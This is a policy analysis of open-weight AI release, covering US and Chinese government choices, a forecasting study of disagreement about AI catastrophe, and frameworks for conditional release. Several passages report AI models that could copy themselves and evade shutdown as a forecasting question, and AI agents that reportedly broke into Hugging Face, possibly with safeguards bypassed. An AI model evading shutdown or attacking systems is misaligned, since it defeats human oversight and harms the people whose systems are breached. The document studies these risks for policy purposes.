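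The episode also shows that which models a government restricts can depend on which restrictions it can enforce. Officials could cut off access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic ran it on machines it controlled. They could not have done so if the weights had been published. Someone looking only at the government's restrictions might wrongly conclude that it considered closed models more dangerous than open ones. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

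By July, the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which prompted the industry's letter defending them. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report calling the spread of these models through American business a security risk. The chairs found that companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them.

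The chairs object mainly to where the models come from. If they thought any open model with these abilities was too dangerous, they would have no reason to want an American equivalent. A hidden flaw in a model that runs a power company's software could do serious damage even if the model was not especially capable, so a person can have this worry without believing that AI could become extremely capable. Keeping the models out of federal contracts might reduce that risk, but it would not reduce misuse, for the reason Amodei gave when arguing against a wider ban on business use.

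American policy in this period is thus a poor guide to what officials expect of AI. The government supported open models in 2025 to promote American influence, and in 2026 some officials wanted to limit Chinese ones for much the same reason. The restrictions on Anthropic show the government's estimate of capability more clearly, but they also reflect concern about foreign access.

### China's openness and its explanations

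China's government has allowed its companies to publish the strongest open-weight models in the world. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision to accept the risks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees, because Xi next spoke about raising awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi also called for better measures against loss of control.

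Chinese policy has long paired development with security. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's rules on generative AI require the state to give them equal emphasis. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 national AI plan, before today's language models existed. Webster concludes that officials want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them.

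Chinese officials could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently considered the risk acceptable. The simplest explanation is that they saw little danger in those particular models. Webster doubts the prediction, often made by foreign observers, that Beijing will close its models once dissidents can use them to organise, because people in China have to verify their identity to reach a large audience online and the authorities watch the main platforms closely. The models also have some political censorship trained into them, and running the best ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason for a crackdown.

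Another explanation for China's openness, suggested by Dean Ball of OpenAI, is that its leaders doubt very powerful AI is coming. If they expected superintelligence, they would hardly let companies give away the steps towards it. Xi's remark about loss of control is only weak evidence against this explanation. As Webster notes, citing the China analyst Matt Sheehan, "control" in Xi's speech means more than preventing an AI system from acting on its own. Also, a leader can ask for precautions against something he considers unlikely.

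The remaining explanations do not require any particular forecast. Chinese companies have few advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. If they publish the weights, users can run the models on machines the companies don't have to supply. Open release has also brought Chinese companies attention, investors and skilled staff. Customers who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may also buy its cloud services. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices, which may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls.

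| Explanation | Capability estimate it assumes | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little present risk | Current models cannot seriously harm China | Officials let companies publish model after model | Later open models were much better at hacking |
| Doubt about very powerful AI | Future models will stay manageable | Openness has continued as models improve | Xi called for measures against loss of control |
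| Shortage of chips | None | Companies struggle to serve users and train at once | Explains the companies' choices better than the government's |
| Wish for adoption | None | Open models have spread Chinese technology abroad | Does not show how much risk officials would accept |

The first two explanations make p small and the other two make B large, and either is enough to favour release. All four can be true at once, so readers cannot tell from China's policy alone how capable its leaders expect AI to become.

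Events after Webster's article make the first explanation less convincing on its own. He wrote on 17 August, when American and British tests still showed the best Chinese open models well behind in hacking. By the end of that month, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, and in November Moonshot published a stronger model. If officials had tolerated open release only because Chinese models were weak at hacking, they had good reason to intervene before either release. They may have judged that foreign companies would suffer most of the attacks, or that the benefits still outweighed the harm. They may also have been slow to act, as NTIA feared the US government would be.

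## Which observations would move each side

Governments rarely say what evidence would make them reverse a policy on open models, but researchers can ask individuals what would change their minds. A *crux* is a factual question whose answer would change a person's position. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed strongly about the dangers of AI to look for cruxes together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that the answer to even one of the best questions the group found would probably close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

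### An adversarial collaboration

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views work together and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change each of their minds. The institute recruited eleven sceptics from its 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The researchers expected the other eleven participants, the concerned group, to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

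The participants worked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned participants still hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to new attention to AI from policymakers and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

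Small changes in belief are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### How the researchers scored a crux

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants forecast 33 of the most promising, all about events by 2030. The participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to work out how likely each participant must think a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen.

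One score, the *value of information*, measures how much a person can expect to change their mind on learning the answer to a question. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, she must lower her estimate to about 15.7%, so that the two possibilities average out to 20%, weighted by their probabilities. This makes the question fairly informative. A question about an alarming event scores poorly if the event is very unlikely. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but that sceptic saw only a 0.25% chance of this by 2030.

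Another score, the *value of discrimination*, measures how much the answer to a question would narrow the gap between two people's views. The question that scored highest was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a laboratory. The table shows the answers of the pair behind the 5% figure, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael.

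| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if they reach it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators found these abilities, both people would become more worried, but Yael's estimate would rise more, widening the gap between them to 30.3 points. If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, so the average future gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than the current gap. The reduction is 5.35% on the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithms.

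Even the best question would change people's estimates only a little, for several reasons. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect to become much more worried, because even a 10% chance of later believing 1% would account for the whole 0.1%. Events before 2030 will also reveal only part of what happens by 2100. Finally, the groups trust different people. The concerned group's most informative question about events by 2030 was whether well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the median sceptic would not change theirs.

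The 5% figure is for a single question. The researchers did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened, and together those could close more of the gap.

Progress in AI's abilities turned out to be a weak crux. In 2023 the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 10%, and the median sceptic put it at 20%. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis. But both groups had said that AI solving such problems would barely change their estimates of catastrophe. People can therefore learn that they underestimated AI without changing their view of what it will do to the world.

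Past accuracy doesn't settle whether to believe superforecasters or specialists. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts from the 2022 tournament with what had happened by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions, and both underestimated AI progress.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below four out of ten. The table gives each group's median forecast that AI would cause at least one of these outcomes.

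| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in these thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

Asking about less extreme outcomes reduced the difference between the groups' estimates for the period before 2100 from more than a hundredfold to less than fivefold. Extending the period past 2100 then removed most of the remaining difference, because the sceptics expected much of the danger to come later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

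Belief in a technical ceiling on AI capability explains little of this disagreement. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would out-think humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant saw an 88% chance. The sceptics doubted that such AI would soon control the physical world, that companies would deploy it widely, or that it would aim to kill everyone.

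People can agree about what AI will be able to do within a thousand years and still disagree about releasing a model today. Someone who expects the danger after 2200 can publish weights now and count on people having generations to prepare. But people with very different forecasts can want the same policy if each thinks the risk is high enough to act on. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die in the same way as to a 25% chance.

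The project was about existential catastrophe, so its scores do not apply directly to open weights. For example, a question about cyberattacks had almost no value to either group. Yet an attack that closed hospitals for a month could matter a lot in deciding whether to publish the next model, even though it would be weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

### What should count for and against open release

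For the release decision, an observation should count if it changes an estimate of the harm from release, of its benefits, or of the danger of concentrated control. These are the main candidates:

| Observation | Whose view it should move | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators trace severe harm to an open-weight model for which the attackers had no good substitute | Supporters of release | Someone had the motive, the model gave them the ability, and defences failed |
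| Highly capable open models stay available for years without severe harm | Supporters of restriction | Attackers had the means and the time, so something else must be stopping them |
| Defenders regularly repair flaws before attackers exploit them | Supporters of restriction | Wide access to AI is helping defence keep up |
| AI capability stalls for several years | Supporters of restriction | Defences can catch up with models already in circulation |
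| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Supporters of release | Society has less time to adapt, and published weights could help others build successors |
| A closed developer uses its models to gain power unlawfully | Supporters of restriction | Concentrated control has caused the harm that openness might prevent |

The opposite of each observation should count too. For example, if attackers consistently found flaws before defenders did, supporters of open release should become less confident that openness improves defence.

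The first row depends on marginal risk. A blackout that criminals could have caused with older tools would not show that publishing the model made much difference.

Years without severe harm are more informative when the models are capable and attackers have had time to adopt them. Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe for evidence of safety. Their warning is right about future models, because a year without severe harm from a weak model is little evidence about a stronger one. But it is still some evidence about the models that people could download that year.

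The race to repair flaws is easier to measure. In June 2026 the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) explains that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. The PHP flaws revealed in October are a bad sign for defenders. According to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), attackers first tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches were released, and mass activity began soon after the release. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

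To see whether attackers or defenders are gaining, researchers could track over several years the share of vulnerable machines that owners had updated before the first attack on each serious flaw. A single case cannot show this. If the share rose as open models improved, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan's belief that defenders can keep up, while a falling share would support the case for longer head starts or for restriction.

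A stall in AI capability is hard to recognise because laboratories may have better models that they have not released. Falling investment could be a useful second sign. If companies' yearly investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, the median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration would lower their estimate of catastrophe from 25% to 10%.

Faster AI research would worry both groups, though not equally. One question was whether the computing power needed to match the best result in a major area of AI would drop a hundredfold within a month. Most participants took this as a sign that AI was improving itself. If it happened, the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would rise to 32% in the concerned group and triple to 0.3% among the sceptics.

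An abuse of power should matter most to people who expect very powerful AI, because they think its owner could do the most with it. Suppose auditors found that a laboratory had secretly trained its best model to favour the laboratory's owners. That would be much stronger evidence of abuse than high prices or an unpopular content policy. It would not automatically favour open weights, however. Someone who thinks attackers would gain too much from the weights could accept the evidence and instead support government action, such as independent audits or breaking up the company.

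### Three quiet months

An example shows why a single observation often changes neither person's view. Suppose a developer publishes a capable open-weight model, and two people estimate the chance that someone will use it within a year to cause severe harm to infrastructure, such as a blackout that lasts for weeks. One says 5% and the other says 60%.

Three months pass without such an attack. Both people think attackers need time to prepare, so they agree that three quiet months had a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, the quiet was certain. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

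new probability = (old × 0.6) / (old × 0.6 + (1 − old) × 1)

For the first person, this is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.95), or about 3%. For the second, it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.40), or about 47%.

Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but neither has to change policy. Suppose the benefits of release, including the value of spreading control, come to 15 and the harm would be 75. Release is then worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. The first person's estimate started below that threshold and the second's started above it, and the evidence moved neither estimate across it.

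More quiet months would eventually matter. If the hypothesis is true, the table's assumed probability is 0.35 for six quiet months and 0.15 for nine.

| Time without severe harm | Person who began at 5% | Person who began at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 47% |
| 6 months | 2% | 34% |
| 9 months | 1% | 18% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% |

The second person would cross the threshold after nine months. After twelve months, the hypothesis is false by definition, but the weights are still in circulation. The second person could reasonably ask the same question about the following year, when attackers will have better tools for using the model and the developer may be deciding whether to publish a stronger one.

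Evidence can push people in the same direction without bringing them closer. The second person's odds were 28.5 times the first person's at the start, and they still are after the quiet months, because both people multiplied their odds by 0.6. Suppose instead that a suspicious blackout occurs, and both consider it three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The first person goes from 5% to 14% and the second from 60% to 82%. The gap grows from 55 percentage points to 68, just as the gap between Blake and Yael would grow if evaluators found dangerous abilities.

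The example also assumes that people have more precise beliefs than most do. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is not always the best tool for AI risk, because ignorance matters more than randomness. In the paper's example, a die has a star on one known side and perhaps on three others, so the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six.

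Similarly, if the second person can say only that the quiet months had a probability between 0.4 and 0.9 under the hypothesis, the answer is between 38% and 57%. That whole range is above the threshold, so the conclusion still holds, but it would not if the threshold were 45%.

### Why events often fail to settle the argument

In the example, both people can tell whether an open-weight model caused the harm, but investigators often can't. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company did not know at first which model was running them. According to a statement quoted by Willison, it could have been a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or "an unrestricted open-weight one". OpenAI later said that its own unreleased models had done it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI has tough questions to answer on Hugging Face attack*.

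If the attackers had been criminals using downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check. A developer can build identifying marks into a model's output, but Tse and colleagues explain that anyone with the weights can remove these marks.

A dangerous open model can look safe if investigators can't tell which attacks used it. Suppose they identify the model in only one in five attacks that used open weights. In a year with three such attacks, the chance that they never identify the model is 0.8³, or 51%, so a year without a proven case would be fairly likely even if open models were doing serious damage. Investigators could identify the model more often if they searched seized computers for model files and if commercial hosts had to keep records of who rented which model. Neither measure would catch a careful state agency that runs the model on its own machines.

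People can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for open models, because an open model helped the defenders after closed ones had refused. Someone worried about loss of control can accept every fact in that letter and conclude that nobody should publish models capable of such a break-in.

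The evidence from the PHP flaws is similarly ambiguous. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Yet attacks began four days before the repairs. These can both be true if defenders found the flaws first but attackers learned of them before the repairs were ready. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, adds that AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes. Many website operators took their sites offline on 21 October as a precaution, so those outages aren't evidence that the sites had been hacked.

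Supporters of open release can argue that AI exposed flaws that had survived for years and that more defenders should have such tools, while supporters of restriction can argue that attackers moved faster than server owners could update and would move faster still with better models. To judge between these arguments, people would need to know when attackers and defenders each found the flaws, which models each used, and how many servers attackers broke into before and after the patch.

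The same problem affected the adversarial collaboration. Ten participants thought that if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, a catastrophe would be more likely. Eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought the growth would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show how powerful AI had become, and others that it would show people could control powerful AI.

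People can reduce this problem by saying what an event would mean before it happens. If someone has written down that repairs arriving after attacks would count against open release, they will find it harder to explain away the PHP case.

### Conditions stated in advance

A few developers and researchers have stated conditions for publishing weights. Thinking Machines, an American AI laboratory that publishes its own models, sets out two in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). The model must be safe, including after someone removes its safeguards, and the surrounding ecosystem must be ready. Readiness depends on whether organisations can repair their systems early, catch attacks in progress and use AI to strengthen their defences.

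The company wants to widen access in stages, choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage. It recognises that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that each expansion also gives access to more people who could misuse them. The same model could fail the tests today and pass later if defences improve.

Thinking Machines applied its approach to two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them internally, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained them further to find their most dangerous abilities. It concluded that publishing Inkling would probably not add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But neither model was at the frontier, so the company mainly had to compare them with models already available to download. It has yet to show how it would apply the second test to a model more dangerous than those.

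The tests also leave a lot to the company's judgement. They don't specify how quickly hospitals must repair their systems, for example, or how much extra help to an attacker is too much. So two people at the company could accept both tests and still disagree about whether a model had passed.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** Developers can publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model maliciously.
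- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as staged release or access for approved users.
- **Red:** Developers suspend release while they evaluate the model again.

The boundaries depend on both what the model can do and how well a society can withstand the harm, so the same model could be red in a country with poorly defended power stations and yellow in one that has secured them. Evidence about defences can therefore change a model's classification, but the framework is hard to apply in practice because weights published in the safer country are also available in the other.

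Tse and colleagues also say they would add loss of control to their framework if evidence showed that open release made it worse. The zones are less useful after a model is published, because if the developer later reclassifies it as red, society has to rely on other defences.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, are stricter about frontier systems. They propose three tiers: deliberately limited models for learning, models for research and development, and frontier systems. Developers could publish weights in the first tier and sometimes in the second, but never in the third. Approved organisations could use frontier systems, but their use would be recorded and the provider could cut off their access.

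A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious its mistakes could be where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. It would go in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so calling a model educational could not put it in the first tier if it was capable enough for the third. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to certify the tiers, which would make it harder for a developer to interpret the conditions in its own favour.

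Those four considerations leave out the strength of society's defences. If hospitals and power companies became much better at stopping attacks, Tse and colleagues would have a reason to allow more releases, but Toh and Jain's criteria would still put the model in the same tier. Someone who expects defences to improve quickly should therefore prefer the zones, while someone who doubts they will loses little by accepting the tiers.

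A condition for changing one's position is most useful if it includes a measurement, a date and someone to judge the result. A supporter of restriction could say that a developer should publish a particular model after twelve months if independent testers find that 90% of essential services repair critical flaws within three days. A supporter of release could promise to back a delay for the next model if investigators traced more than $1 billion of damage to the last one. These numbers are only examples, but people could check whether they had been met and would notice if someone changed them later.

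Dated forecasts can work in the same way. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

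This is a change of belief in response to evidence, but it moved people further in a direction they already leaned. In a restatement published the same day, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human institutions to set the pace of AI's effects. The two groups disagree partly about whether faster work inside a laboratory shows that AI can take over the whole research process.

The new forecast is easier to check than most claims in the dispute. If 2027 ends with no slowdown and laboratories still depend on their best human researchers, the AI Futures Project should lengthen its forecasts, and people who favour restriction mainly because they expect a runaway loop should become less confident. If AI has replaced those researchers by then, people who support open release because they expect years to prepare will have to reconsider how much time they have.
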